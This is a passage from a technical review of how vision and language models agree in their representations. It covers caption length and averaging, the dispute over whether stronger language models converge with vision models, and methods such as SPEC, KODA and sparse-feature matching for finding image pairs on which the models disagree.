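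He et al. conclude that the agreement comes from an image's meaning rather than its appearance. The image edits mostly support this, since removing the background also removes information about where the objects are and what surrounds them. But DINOv2 learned by matching differently coloured views of the same image, so its tolerance of greyscale comes partly from its training. Greyscale did slightly reduce agreement with three newer families of language model, perhaps because captions often mention colours.

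Scrambling the captions lowered the scores more than cutting them down to their nouns, even though scrambled captions keep every word. One possible explanation is that word order carries meaning, as in "dog chases man". Another is that a random order changes the caption's embedding in ways that can't be predicted from an image. This would explain why scrambling made caption embeddings harder to predict but not image embeddings. With the newer language models, however, all three caption edits lowered the scores in both directions, so random variation in the target can't be the whole explanation.

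### Many captions for one image, many images for one caption

Most tests of agreement pair each image with one caption, although any photograph has many valid captions and most captions fit many photographs. Koepke and colleagues added generated pictures for each text prompt, which lowered the neighbour score but not RSA or CKA. The same happened when they kept the photographs fixed and added up to 11 generated captions for each. The neighbour score with $k=10$ fell from 0.110 to 0.008, but RSA stayed between 0.37 and 0.40 and CKA between 0.47 and 0.50.

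The cause is the same as with the pictures. Each caption now has ten other captions that describe the same image. If these are its ten nearest neighbours in the language model, the score is exactly 0, however good the neighbours are in both models.

Koepke and colleagues found a similar decline in real Wikipedia data, using 4,975 captions with five different images each and 4,975 images with five different captions each. With the fixed-radius version of the score, and with all the captions of one image treated as a single item, agreement stayed stable as they added captions or images.

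Extra captions increase agreement between vision and language models when researchers average the captions' embeddings. For each COCO photograph, He and colleagues started with the five captions written by people and added ten paraphrases by a Gemini model. Agreement rose until they averaged about ten captions, then levelled off. When they paired the averages with the wrong images, agreement stayed near zero, so averaging alone doesn't create it.

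Gemini generated the paraphrases from the five human captions, without access to the photograph, so they could add new wording but no new facts about the image. The gain from the sixth caption to the tenth must therefore have come from averaging out accidents of phrasing. Averaging also helped with scrambled captions, which fits this explanation. Part of the disagreement on single short captions is noise from how one person worded one sentence.

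Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, joined up to ten human captions into one text for each of 1,024 short videos. The best neighbour score for an image model was about 0.2 with one frame and one caption, but some pairs of models came close to 0.4 with several frames and several captions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the low scores in earlier work are largely due to thin test data. This partly answers Huh and colleagues' question about what their score of 0.16 meant, though videos and Wikipedia images are not directly comparable.

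### How much detail helps

Adding detail to captions stops helping at roughly 150 words, the combined length of ten captions of about 15 words each. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe each image at seven lengths, from fewer than 15 words to more than 1,000. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA between DINOv2 and a set of language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64 as the descriptions got longer, and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. Nearly all of that gain came by 250 words. On the ImageNet photographs, scores levelled off between 100 and 250 words, well below the scores for two vision models compared with each other.

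The original Wikipedia captions did worse than even the shortest Gemini captions. They also lowered agreement between language models. Pairs of language models had RSA scores of 0.92 to 0.99 with Gemini captions of any length, but a pair from different families scored 0.75 with the original captions. Both models read the same captions, so neither should have had information the other lacked. The drop probably occurred because a caption such as "Town hall" gives a model so little information that small differences between models determine how the captions rank by similarity.

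Herbst and colleagues instead asked Qwen3-8B to shorten long human captions to 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of their original length, though the shortest version of the teddy bear caption has 35 words, which is closer to 20%. Shorter captions lowered the scores. But DINOv2 and DINOv3 paired with the best text embedders still scored above CLIP and SigLIP 2 at every length, and pairs of models from the same modality still scored highest. Comparing two pairs of models on the same captions is therefore safer than interpreting either pair's score on its own.

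Even this controlled test changes more than the amount of detail. Herbst and colleagues told the summarising model not to add anything, but its half-length caption puts the bear's paws on the floor, which the original doesn't mention. Caption length is also a poor guide to quality in general, and Bavaresco and colleagues found that it doesn't determine how well captions match brain responses.

### When another vision model writes the captions

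People rarely write 500 words about a photograph, so the evidence on very long captions comes from machine-written ones. Gemini's description of an image reflects whatever its own visual processing kept. A language model given that description is therefore no longer independent of vision models, even if it was trained only on text.

Gemini's captions could raise or lower agreement with DINOv2. If Gemini represents two photographs as similar, it may describe them in similar phrases. The captions would then partly reflect which images a vision model represents as similar, which would raise agreement. If Gemini misses or misidentifies something, agreement would fall for reasons unrelated to the language model being tested.

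*Lost in Embeddings* (2025) gives some evidence of the second effect. It examined the connector, the part of a vision-language model that converts image features into a form the language model can use. For each image, the study measured how hard it was to recover the original features from the connector's output. In two of the three models, images with poorly preserved features tended to get worse captions. On a standard measure of similarity to human captions, Idefics2 scored 41 for the quarter of COCO images that lost the most and 66 for the quarter that lost the least. The third model, Qwen-2.5-VL, showed little difference. The correlation across individual images was weak, at −0.21 for Idefics2 and −0.08 for LLaVA.

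Human captions avoid the problem, and on DOCCI they give neighbour scores above 0.3. But DOCCI captions average about 140 tokens, which is about the length at which longer Gemini captions stop raising the score. A useful control would have people and several captioning models describe the same photographs at the same length. If agreement with DINOv2 depended strongly on which model wrote the captions, part of the score would come from the captioner.

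### Do stronger language models agree more with vision models?

The quality of captions also matters to a dispute about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models agreed more with vision models, and they expected the trend to continue. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia images. They fitted a straight line to the 19 models from the original study, relating alignment to benchmark performance, and checked how well it predicted the 36 newer ones:

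$$R^2_{\text{new}}=1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the alignment of a newer model, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction, and $\bar a$ is the average alignment of the newer models. A negative value means the line predicts worse than guessing the average.

On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the values ran from −0.58 to −1.75. Newer models performed better on the tests without agreeing more with DINOv2. On two tests closer to ordinary next-word prediction, the values were 0.30 and 0.49, but they became negative when Koepke and colleagues measured alignment with calibrated RSA or CKA. Newer models without instruction tuning levelled off too, so the tuning doesn't explain the result.

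Herbst and colleagues replied that the captions were to blame. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 and correlated the neighbour score with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about a tenth | 0.59 | 0.005 |
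| DOCCI, full length | 0.66 | 0.001 |

The correlation with ARC, a set of science questions, was 0.73 on the full DOCCI captions. The correlation with GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, was not significant. Since the shortened DOCCI captions kept most of the trend, Herbst and colleagues argue that captions need to be clean and visually informative, but not necessarily long.

This is plausible, but 21 models are too few to establish it. The 95% interval is about 0.32 to 0.85 for the DOCCI correlation and about 0.03 to 0.74 for the Wikipedia correlation. These intervals mostly overlap, and the real uncertainty is larger because models from the same family aren't independent.

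The two findings are compatible. If alignment rises among weak models and then flattens, the correlation across all models will be positive, but a line fitted to the older models will not predict the newer ones. Herbst and colleagues included older models such as BLOOMZ, which could produce much of the correlation. Settling the dispute would require running Koepke and colleagues' extrapolation test on the DOCCI captions. Both studies rely on open models because researchers need access to the internal layers, so neither can show what happens with the strongest closed models.

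### Missing information or different organisation?

Koepke and colleagues take the plateau at 100 to 250 words as evidence that the remaining gap between vision and language models comes from how they organise information, because language models given the same captions still agree closely with each other.

The plateau doesn't establish this by itself. A captioner can run out of useful things to say long before it has described everything a vision model uses. For the longest captions, Gemini was instructed to keep adding textures, materials and lighting until it reached 1,000 words. Many of those extra words may repeat what the first 250 conveyed, while still omitting details such as the exact angle of a head or the spacing of the trees. The close agreement among language models doesn't settle the question either, because they would agree just as well if the captions had left out the same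 things for all of them.

Pooling is another possible cause. Koepke and colleagues averaged over all the words, which gives each new detail in a long description less weight than the last, so a caption could keep gaining information while its embedding hardly changed. They could check this by repeating the length experiment with text embedders built for long documents.

Other experiments give better evidence for a difference in organisation, because they hold the caption's information fixed. Wang and colleagues found that agreement rose when they added a cue to imagine seeing the scene, though the cue contains no facts about the image. Balestriero and LeCun compared two text encoders of the same size, trained on the same texts. The one trained to match different descriptions of an image agreed better with DINOv2 than the one trained to predict the next word. Both were tested on the same captions,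 so information missing from the captions can't explain the lower score.

These results show that organisation accounts for part of the gap, at least with short captions. They don't show how much of the gap would remain if the text contained everything the vision model uses. One way to find out is to take the directions on which two vision models agree but language models don't, and train a simple model to predict them from caption embeddings of new photographs. If it succeeds, the text contains the information, but the information has little effect on the distances between embeddings. If it fails for every embedder and caption length, the information is probably missing from the captions.

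### Rebuilding the image from its text

Koepke and colleagues propose a more direct test of what captions contain. They would turn an image into text, turn the text back into an image, and compare the result with the original. If a text of under a thousand words can describe an image without loss, captions can stand in for images with no information missing. If it can't, they suggest finding out which images or features survive the round trip.

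In *Letting the neural code speak*, a study of visual neurons in monkeys, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro to write captions with enough visual detail to reconstruct each image. The image generator Imagen 4.0 then produced a new picture from each caption, and the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the DINOv3 embeddings of the original and the new picture. The new pictures were much closer to their originals than to random images. A parrot kept its colours and posture, and a car wheel kept its orange paint, but fine details varied.

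Beating random images is an easy test, because a picture of any parrot would probably pass. A stricter test would count how many photographs in a collection of millions are closer to the original than the rebuilt picture is. If there are none, the caption contains nearly everything that DINOv3 uses to tell photographs apart. Any difference between DINOv3 and a language model given the same caption would then be in how they organise the information.

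A failure would be harder to interpret, since the generator may have ignored part of the caption. Producing several pictures from the same caption would help. If the caption gives a bear's pose and the pose still changes from picture to picture, the generator failed to follow it. If the caption doesn't mention the pose, it varies because the caption left it unspecified. A success can also mislead, because a generator can fill in a typical detail that happens to be right.

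Lad and colleagues also used RSA to compare neurons instead of images. For each neuron, Gemini condensed the captions of the photographs that most excited the neuron into a short description of what they had in common, and Imagen produced new pictures from that description. The researchers then checked whether neurons with similar activity also had similar descriptions. In a mid-level visual area, neural activity had a correlation of 0.36 with the language embeddings of the descriptions and 0.43 with the DINOv3 embeddings of the new pictures. In the first visual area of the cortex, the figures were 0.23 and 0.34.

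The generator used only the text, so anything that distinguished one neuron's pictures from another's had to come from the words. It also added general knowledge of how things look, as the language model did for the fried rice. The descriptions matched the neurons better as pictures, with that knowledge added, than as language embeddings, so the embeddings must have given little weight to some of the visual information in the text.

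## Finding the image pairs on which two models disagree

A set of 1,000 images gives each model 499,500 pairwise distances. To find the outlier pairs among them, researchers need a rule for comparing each entry in one model's dissimilarity matrix with the same entry in the other's. They also need two lists: one of pairs that are similar in the vision model and dissimilar in the language model, and one of pairs with the reverse pattern.

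### Rules for single pairs

The simplest rule is to subtract one model's cosine similarity for a pair from the other's and keep the pairs with a large difference. Gideoni and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for DINOv3 and a small text embedder, and about 2% of COCO pairs exceeded it. The two photographs of a small bird on a branch had a difference of 1.03.

The 2% figure adds little to what the gap between the two models already shows. Their root-mean-square gap was about 0.17, and if the differences followed a bell curve around zero with that spread, about 1.5% of them would exceed 0.4. The same calculation for DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, whose gap was about 0.55, gives 46%. Most of that gap is probably a difference in scale. Language model B in the four-image example is an extreme case. It ranks the pairs exactly as the vision model does, but four of its six cosines differ from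 the vision model's by more than 0.4.

A second rule avoids this problem by replacing each cosine with its rank among all 499,500 pairs before subtracting. But ranks exaggerate small differences wherever many pairs have nearly the same cosine. Suppose a model's cosines follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising a cosine by 0.01 moves a pair up by about 20,000 places in the middle of the curve, but by only about 200 places three standard deviations above it. The largest rank differences can therefore come from pairs that are not especially similar in either model. Ranks also discard the spread of a model's cosines. If all of them lie between 0.80 and 0.82, the top and bottom pairs are almost equally similar, but their ranks are as far apart as in any other model.

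The third rule predicts one model's cosines from the other's and keeps the pairs with the largest errors. If $v_{ij}$ is the vision model's cosine for images $i$ and $j$, and $t_{ij}$ is the language model's cosine for their captions, the error, or residual, is

$$e_{ij}=t_{ij}-(a+b\,v_{ij})$$

where $a$ and $b$ define the best-fitting straight line. This removes a constant offset and a uniform stretch. For language model B, no residual exceeds 0.03. If the true relation is curved, however, the line misses systematically at the ends, which is where the most similar pairs are.

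Residuals have another weakness when the two models agree only moderately. If the models' cosines have a correlation of $r$, the residuals have a correlation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ with the language model's cosines. For $r=0.55$ that is 0.84, so the pairs with the highest positive residuals are largely those with the most similar captions. Predicting the vision model's cosines from the language model's instead gives a different list.

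A more cautious rule keeps a pair only if it is among the most similar 1% in one model and in the less similar half in the other. This rule ignores changes in rank near the middle, and rescaling the similarities doesn't affect it as long as their order stays the same. Percentiles can still be misleading when a model's cosines are packed into a narrow range, so it helps to record the raw cosines as well.

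### Groups of images that only one model puts close together

Even a good rule for picking pairs produces hundreds of them, and a list makes it hard to see what they have in common. Ten photographs that one model groups together and the other scatters would produce 45 pairs, spread through the list. Several methods therefore look for groups of images directly.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, start from neighbour ranks. For each image, they rank all the others by distance, separately in model $A$ and model $B$. If $\bar D_A^{ij}$ is the rank of image $j$ among the neighbours of image $i$ in model $A$, the difference between the models is

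$$G_{A,B}^{ij}=\tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{\bar D_A^{ij}-\bar D_B^{ij}}{\min(\bar D_A^{ij},\bar D_B^{ij})}\right)$$

Negative values mean the images are closer in $A$. The function tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the values approach those limits. Kondapaneni and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05 or 0.1.

Dividing by the smaller rank gives close neighbours more weight. Suppose one image has rank 500 in $A$ and 600 in $B$, and another has rank 1 in $A$ and 101 in $B$. Both differ by 100 places, but only the second goes from nearest neighbour to distant one. With $\gamma=0.1$, the weighted difference is −0.02 for the first image and almost exactly −1 for the second.

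The remaining steps turn this table into pictures:

1. Convert each entry into an affinity, $\exp(-\beta G)$, with $\beta=5$. The pair with ranks 500 and 600 gets an affinity of about 1.1, and the pair with ranks 1 and 101 gets about 148. Average the two directions, since image $i$ may rank $j$ differently from how $j$ ranks $i$.
2. Apply spectral clustering, which divides the images into groups while cutting as little affinity as possible. Ask for one group more than needed and discard the one with the lowest average affinity, where the models mostly agree.
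3. In each remaining group, find the image with the highest total affinity to its closest companions, and show them together as a grid of nine.
4. Swap $A$ and $B$ and repeat, because the method finds only the groups that are tighter in the first model.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the method on models with planted differences. For example, they trained one small network on handwritten digits with every 5 labelled as a 3, so that it would confuse the two. In another test, they described bird photographs by 112 scores for visible traits and deleted the spotted-wing score from one copy. The method recovered the planted difference in every digit comparison they showed. In the bird test, its grids showed mostly spotted birds for the copy that kept the score and a mix of spotted and unspotted birds for the other. Standard methods that describe each model separately, such as k-means clustering,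 did much worse, and in the digit comparisons at most two of their six grids related to the planted difference.

That is encouraging, although the planted differences were fairly clean and the researchers judged the grids themselves. They also used a numerical score, the share of image pairs in the grids that are closer in the intended model. The score favours their method somewhat, because the method selects images by the same neighbour ranks that the score uses. They also warn that two methods can have equal scores and show quite different things.

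No one had planted a difference between DINOv2 and its predecessor, DINO. On photographs of apes and monkeys, most of the groups specific to DINOv2 corresponded to a kind of animal, such as tan gibbons or gibbons with white cheeks. Several groups specific to DINO corresponded to the conditions in which the photograph was taken, such as animals behind fencing or seen through glass.

Before looking for groups of images, researchers can also fit a linear map that brings one model's representations as close as possible to the other's. In a comparison of CLIP with a version trained further on wildlife photographs, a group of maples in autumn colours no longer appeared after this step. Kondapaneni and colleagues concluded that both models could represent the group but that one gave it less weight. In a comparison of vision and language models, the same step could help show whether a model lacks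 information or only gives it little weight, provided there are enough images to fit the map reliably.

*Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) later reused the neighbour ranks and local weighting to train one model to imitate another.

### Groups from the difference between two similarity matrices

Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, subtract whole matrices. Their method, SPEC, takes each model's table of similarities between all $n$ images, $K_1$ and $K_2$, and computes the eigenvectors of

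$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{n}(K_1-K_2)$$

Each eigenvector assigns one number to every image. If its eigenvalue is large and positive, the images with the largest numbers are close together in the first model and spread out in the second.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images all have a similarity of 1 to each other in the vision model and 0 in the language model, and that the models agree on everything else. The top eigenvector then has equal values for those 100 images and 0 for the rest, and its eigenvalue is 99/1,000, or about 0.1. A single pair with the same disagreement would give an eigenvalue of only 0.001. SPEC is therefore suited to large groups and would easily miss an isolated pair, however strongly the models disagree on it.

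Jalali and colleagues prove that the method isolates a group under certain conditions. If $v$ is an eigenvector of length 1, the part of it that falls on images outside the group has a length of at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\epsilon_1^2+\epsilon_2}}{\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ measures how similar the group is to other images in the first model, $\epsilon_2$ measures how tightly the second model groups its images, and $\gamma$ is the gap between the eigenvalue and the largest eigenvalue obtainable from the other images alone. In the example with 100 images, the bound is 0.64, although the true value is 0. The theorem explains when the method should work, but it guarantees little for 1,000 images.

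Scale is a problem here too. If one model's cosines are all about 0.5 higher than the other's, the difference between the two tables contains a component that covers every image and has an eigenvalue of about 0.5, five times that of the group of 100. Jalali and colleagues reduce the problem by using a Gaussian similarity, which falls from 1 towards 0 as distance increases. They choose its width for each model so that the largest eigenvalues of the two tables differ by less than 0.01.

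SPEC was tested on photographs from ten ImageNet classes with unrelated words printed on them. The groups specific to CLIP's image encoder matched the printed words, while those specific to DINOv2 matched the visual content. DINOv2 grouped photographs of dogs mainly by breed, and CLIP grouped them by the dogs' gestures.

Subtracting the matrices does not ensure that the second model leaves a group ungrouped. Suppose one set of images has a grouping strength of 0.30 in the vision model and 0.15 in the language model, and another has 0.10 and 0.001. SPEC ranks the first set higher, because its difference is 0.15, even though the language model groups it quite strongly. Wu, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *KODA*, therefore set an explicit limit:

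$$\max_x\; x^{\top}K_A\,x\quad\text{subject to}\quad x^{\top}K_B\,x\le\epsilon,\quad \|x\|=1$$

The vector $x$ again assigns a number to every image. The first expression measures how strongly model $A$ groups together the images that have large numbers, and the limit $\epsilon$ keeps model $B$'s grouping of those images weak. With a limit of 0.01, only the second set in the example qualifies.

The solution is an eigenvector of $K_A-\lambda K_B$, and the algorithm searches for a value of $\lambda$ that satisfies the limit. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the matrix that SPEC uses, so KODA in effect adds an adjustable penalty. To find further groups, KODA repeats the search among vectors perpendicular to those already found.

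On photographs of animal faces, with the tightest limit, the ratio of strength in DINOv2 to strength in CLIP was about 20 times higher for KODA's top group than for SPEC's. Some of that advantage is built in, because KODA directly limits strength in CLIP. In a more informative check on dog breeds, KODA found groups that closely matched the breeds on which the two models' similarities differed most, without using the breed labels.

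The groups also depend on choices unrelated to the models. Wu and colleagues found different groups when they replaced Gaussian similarity with cosine similarity. The groups varied more with 2,000 images, the smallest number they tried, than with 16,000, so results from only 1,000 images would need particular caution.

### Starting from features instead of pairs

Another approach breaks each model's embeddings into features, then looks for features that one model has and the other lacks. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne did this for 21 encoders in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder on each encoder's embeddings. Each autoencoder had eight times as many features as the embedding has dimensions, with at most 32 features active at once.

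They gave the image encoders the photographs and the text encoders the captions. For each feature $i$ of model $A$, they found the feature of model $B$ whose activity correlated most closely with it over the same items, and called that correlation $\rho_i$. The overall score is the weighted average

$$\mathrm{score}(A\to B)=\frac{\sum_i S_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

where $S_i$ is the total activity of feature $i$, so features that are often strongly active count for more. Using correlations also makes the scale of the embeddings matter much less than it does for raw cosines.

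The table gives the average scores for ten large encoders on COCO. Six of the ten come from jointly trained models such as CLIP.

| Direction | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder to image encoder | 0.265 | 0.463 |
| Image encoder to text encoder | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| Text encoder to image encoder | 0.173 | 0.168 |
| Text encoder to text encoder | 0.249 | 0.367 |

In the last layer, image encoders matched text encoders almost as well as they matched each other. This also held for models trained separately, such as DINOv2, which scored 0.216 with the text-only BERT and 0.270 with an image classifier. A score of 0.216 is far above chance, since shuffling the images lowered the score between two autoencoders trained on the same CLIP encoder from 0.585 to 0.0125. In the opposite direction, from BERT to DINOv2, the score was only 0.136, which suggests that more of BERT's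 features lack a close visual counterpart.

Cornet and colleagues then looked for individual features of CLIP's image encoder that had better matches in each of two text-only models, BERT and DeBERTa, than in any of three vision models trained without text. These included features for the rooms of a house, pets in unusual situations and types of vehicle. One kind of vehicle feature responds to steam trains, freight trains and high-speed trains, which look quite different.

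Researchers can use such a feature to decide where to look for outlier pairs. For example, a steam train and a high-speed train may have similar captions but be far apart in DINOv2. The feature alone doesn't prove that they are far apart, because it may have little variance, so researchers still have to check the pair in both dissimilarity matrices. A more direct search would start from DINOv2's own features and list those with no good match in a text-only model.

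### Which methods researchers have tried on vision and language

Researchers have tested most of these methods only on models that take the same kind of input, or on models trained jointly on images and text.

| Method | Models compared | Vision model against text-only model? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of raw cosines (Gideoni and colleagues) | DINOv3 and a text embedder | Yes |
| Neighbour ranks and clustering (Kondapaneni and colleagues) | Image models only | No |
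| SPEC (Jalali and colleagues) | Image encoders with each other, text encoders with each other | No |
| KODA (Wu and colleagues) | DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder; pairs of jointly trained models | No |
| Sparse features (Cornet and colleagues) | 21 encoders, including DINOv2 and BERT | Yes |

Nothing in the mathematics prevents wider use. The neighbour-rank method, SPEC and KODA all need only two tables over the same items, and one table can come from photographs and the other from captions. (When Wu and colleagues compared jointly trained models, they multiplied each model's image similarities by its caption similarities. A comparison of vision with language has to keep the two apart.)

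The local weighting may cause problems, however. If a photograph's nearest neighbour in the vision model ranks eleventh in the language model, the formula with $\gamma=0.1$ gives −0.76. Vision and language models share only about one in seven of their ten nearest neighbours, even among 1,024 images, so nearly every photograph would probably have strong values. Some of these would reflect only the wording of a caption. Averaging several captions per image, or using a smaller $\gamma$, should help.

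### How false discoveries arise

With 499,500 pairs, some will look extreme even if no particular feature separates the models. Suppose two models have an RSA score of 0.55, roughly what Koepke and colleagues found for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, and their similarities follow a joint normal distribution. About 180 of the 4,995 pairs that are most similar in the vision model (the top 1%) would then fall in the less similar half in the language model. Many small, unrelated differences between the models can add up to a large one for a few pairs, and people who look for an explanation of those pairs will tend to find one.

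A second vision model is a better baseline for the number of outlier pairs than shuffled captions. If two vision models disagree with each other on 150 pairs by the same rule, 180 disagreements with a language model are unremarkable. Shuffling the captions gives a good baseline for an overall score, but it would put about 2,500 of the 4,995 pairs in the less similar half. Real models produce far fewer outliers than that, and the number of outliers doesn't show whether any one of them is meaningful.

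Pairs also depend on each other, because every image belongs to 999 of them. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 captions are wrong. Each of those ten images forms 990 pairs with the correctly captioned images, and the ten form 45 pairs among themselves:

$$10\times 990+45=9{,}945$$

That is 2% of all pairs, the same share that exceeded the cosine threshold in the test with DINOv3. Most of the affected pairs won't become outliers, since two unrelated photographs usually stay dissimilar whatever the caption. But in a set with 50 other cats and 50 trains, a photograph of a cat with a caption describing a train could form an outlier pair with every cat, because the captions differ, and with every train, because the images differ. Ten such errors could produce about 1,000 outlier pairs, more than five times the 180 expected from ordinary scatter.

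Bad captions are a realistic worry. Bavaresco and colleagues had five vision-language models each write short descriptions of the same photographs. On inspection, the descriptions were mostly correct, but some included wrong counts or invented content. An invented object can move a caption's embedding a long way, whereas a wrong count may hardly move it.

### A routine for checking outlier pairs

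An image's nearest neighbours can also vary from one vision encoder to another. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of each ImageNet photograph's 50 nearest neighbours one image encoder shared with several others. The overlap varied widely between photographs, and a small network could predict it from a single encoder's embedding of the photograph, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.77 for six encoders. Some photographs are therefore likely to produce outliers whatever the second model is, so it makes sense to examine individual images before interpreting pairs.

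The following routine deals with the main sources of error:

1. **Fix the rule first.** Choose the thresholds before looking at any pictures, and keep the two directions of disagreement separate.
2. **Count outliers per image.** With 180 outlier pairs among 1,000 images, the average image belongs to 0.36 of them. An image that belongs to 40 needs a look at its caption, and at whether the photograph has a near-duplicate or is damaged. Correct or remove it, then run the rule again.
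3. **Repeat with a second vision model.** It should have a different training method, such as MAE alongside DINOv3. If the second model does not reproduce the vision side of the disagreement, the pair reveals something about one vision model and little about vision models in general.
4. **Repeat with a second text embedder,** from a different family, for the same reason.
5. **Repeat with a second caption** by another person or captioning model. If a pair stops being an outlier when only the wording changes, the disagreement came from the caption.
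6. **Keep the pairs that survive,** and report how many dropped out at each step.

Repeats with a new model or caption can use somewhat looser thresholds than the original search. Pairs selected for an extreme difference are usually extreme partly by chance, so the difference tends to shrink in a repeat even when it is real. For instance, a pair in the top 1% for the first vision model might only need to be in the top 5% for the second.

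The routine discards some real findings, because a distinction that only one vision model has learned will fail the third step. Groups found by clustering, SPEC or KODA also need to be checked on new images. If "animals behind fencing" is a real group in one model, new photographs of animals behind fencing should also be close together in that model and scattered in the other.

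## What an outlier pair shows about what the models encode

Even a pair that passes these checks may reflect missing information, different weights or a quirk of the embeddings unrelated to the photographs. Two COCO pairs are a useful test case because the models disagree about them in opposite directions.

### How unusual the two COCO pairs are

The two city scenes, one with red buses and one of an old building at night, have a cosine of 0.96 in DINOv3, and their captions have a cosine of 0.44. The two small birds on branches have a cosine of −0.06 in DINOv3, and their captions have a cosine of 0.97. Whether 0.44 and −0.06 are low depends on the cosines each model gives for unrelated photographs or their captions. Gideoni and colleagues do not report the distribution of either model's cosines, but a rough estimate is possible.

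A cosine of −0.06 is below average in any model. If $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are the embeddings of a collection, scaled to length 1, then

$$\Bigl\|\sum_i u_i\Bigr\|^2=n+\sum_{i\neq j}u_i\cdot u_j\ \ge\ 0$$

because a squared length cannot be negative. The average cosine over all pairs is therefore at least −1/(n−1), which is practically zero for a collection as large as COCO. So DINOv3 puts the two birds further apart than an average pair of photographs.

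The text embedder probably places the two city scenes, whose captions have a cosine of 0.44, closer together than most pairs. If a pair has a caption cosine above 0.44 and an image cosine below 0.04, the two cosines differ by more than 0.4, which is true of only about 2% of pairs. If half of all pairs had an image cosine below 0.04, and image and caption cosines were independent, then at most about 4% of pairs could have a caption cosine above 0.44. The true share may be higher, because similar photographs tend to have similar captions, but it is probably still less than half. A rule that requires the pair to be in the less similar half for one model would therefore keep the birds and probably drop the city scenes.

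Gideoni and colleagues also show six pairs sampled at random from the 2%. In three, the caption cosines are 0.43 to 0.50 and the image cosines are 0.03 to 0.05. In the other three, the image cosines are 0.37, 0.27 and 0.09, and the caption cosines are −0.04, −0.15 and −0.36. None of these values is close to 0.96. A caption cosine of 0.43 counts as similar here, while 0.44 counted as dissimilar for the city scenes. The pair with cosines of 0.09 and −0.36 is not similar in either model. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the examples seem to be errors by the models.

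COCO's training set has more than 80,000 photographs, which form more than 3 billion pairs, so 2% is more than 60 million. If the sample is typical, the models disagree much less about most of these pairs than about the buses or the birds.

### Similar photographs with dissimilar captions

The city photographs may be close in DINOv3 because they share a layout or viewpoint that neither caption mentions, such as a tower rising behind a street. Shared colour is a less likely reason, since one photograph is a night scene and DINOv3's training matches differently coloured views of the same image.

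If a shared layout is responsible, captions that describe the layout should be much more similar than the original ones. Researchers can test this by recaptioning both photographs to describe where the buildings stand and how high the camera is. They also need to recaption some random pairs, because captions that follow the same instructions resemble each other anyway. A rise in the city pair's cosine from 0.44 to 0.70 would be good evidence if random pairs rose from 0.10 to 0.15, but not if they rose from 0.10 to 0.36.

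Alternatively, the caption writers may have picked different details from similar scenes. One wrote about the buses, and another about a spire and the time of day. Each photograph has five captions, so there are 25 ways to pair captions across the two photographs. If the choice of detail is responsible, some of these pairs should have high cosines, for instance where both writers described the buildings. If all 25 cosines are equally low, the writers consistently mentioned different things in the two scenes, and one writer's unlucky choice can't explain the result.

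Editing one photograph tests whether DINOv3's similarity depends on the tower. If it does, painting out the tower should lower the cosine a lot, and painting out an equally large area elsewhere should lower it less. The second edit is necessary because any retouching changes the embedding a little.

### Similar captions with dissimilar photographs

For the birds, the captions may be too short to tell the two scenes apart. The captions of both photographs mention little more than a small bird and a branch. If this is the explanation, any two of these captions should be about equally similar, whether they describe the same photograph or different ones.

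The figure of 0.97 fits this prediction, because it compares averages over five captions. Suppose that two captions of the same photograph have an average cosine of 0.70. The average of five such embeddings then has a squared length of (1 + 4 × 0.70)/5 = 0.76. For two of these averages to have a cosine of 0.97, captions of different photographs must have an average cosine of 0.97 × 0.76, or 0.74. In that case the captions would contain almost nothing that separates the two photographs. (For the city scenes, the same arithmetic turns 0.44 into 0.33.)

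The two photographs share a category, but their DINOv3 cosine may be low because their settings differ, or because the birds differ in species, pose or size in the frame. If the setting matters most, pasting one bird onto the other's background should raise the image cosine sharply. If the cosine barely changes, the low value is more likely due to differences between the birds.

Both explanations can be true at once. Researchers can test how much the language model contributes to the high caption similarity by writing new captions that give the species, pose and background. If the caption cosine falls a long way, the original captions left out details the language model needed to distinguish the photographs. If it stays near 0.97 even though a person could easily match each caption to its photograph, the text embedding mostly reflects the shared category.

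### Quirks of the embeddings

Sometimes the similarity has little to do with the photographs. For example, one number in the embedding may be very large for every image. If that number is 9 and each embedding has norm 10, it accounts for 81 of the 100 units of squared norm, so two otherwise unrelated images have a cosine similarity of 0.81.

Such an artefact should disappear when researchers subtract the average embedding, replace the class token with an average over the patches, or switch to an encoder with a different training method. A real shared layout should remain after at least the first two changes, and if it also remains after the switch of encoder, that is stronger evidence that it is real.

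### From one pair to many

If viewpoint explains why DINOv3 represents certain photographs as similar when their captions are not, many of these outlier pairs should share a viewpoint. Researchers can test this by labeling the viewpoint in 200 outlier pairs and in 200 other pairs with equally dissimilar captions. If, for example, 60% of the outlier pairs and 15% of the others shared a viewpoint, that would support the explanation.

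Software can suggest which attributes to label. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) describes VisDiff, a method for finding what separates two sets of images. A language model proposes differences based on captions of a sample from each set, and CLIP then scores every proposal on all the images. In one example, the method correctly found that one set showed people practising yoga and the other showed people meditating.

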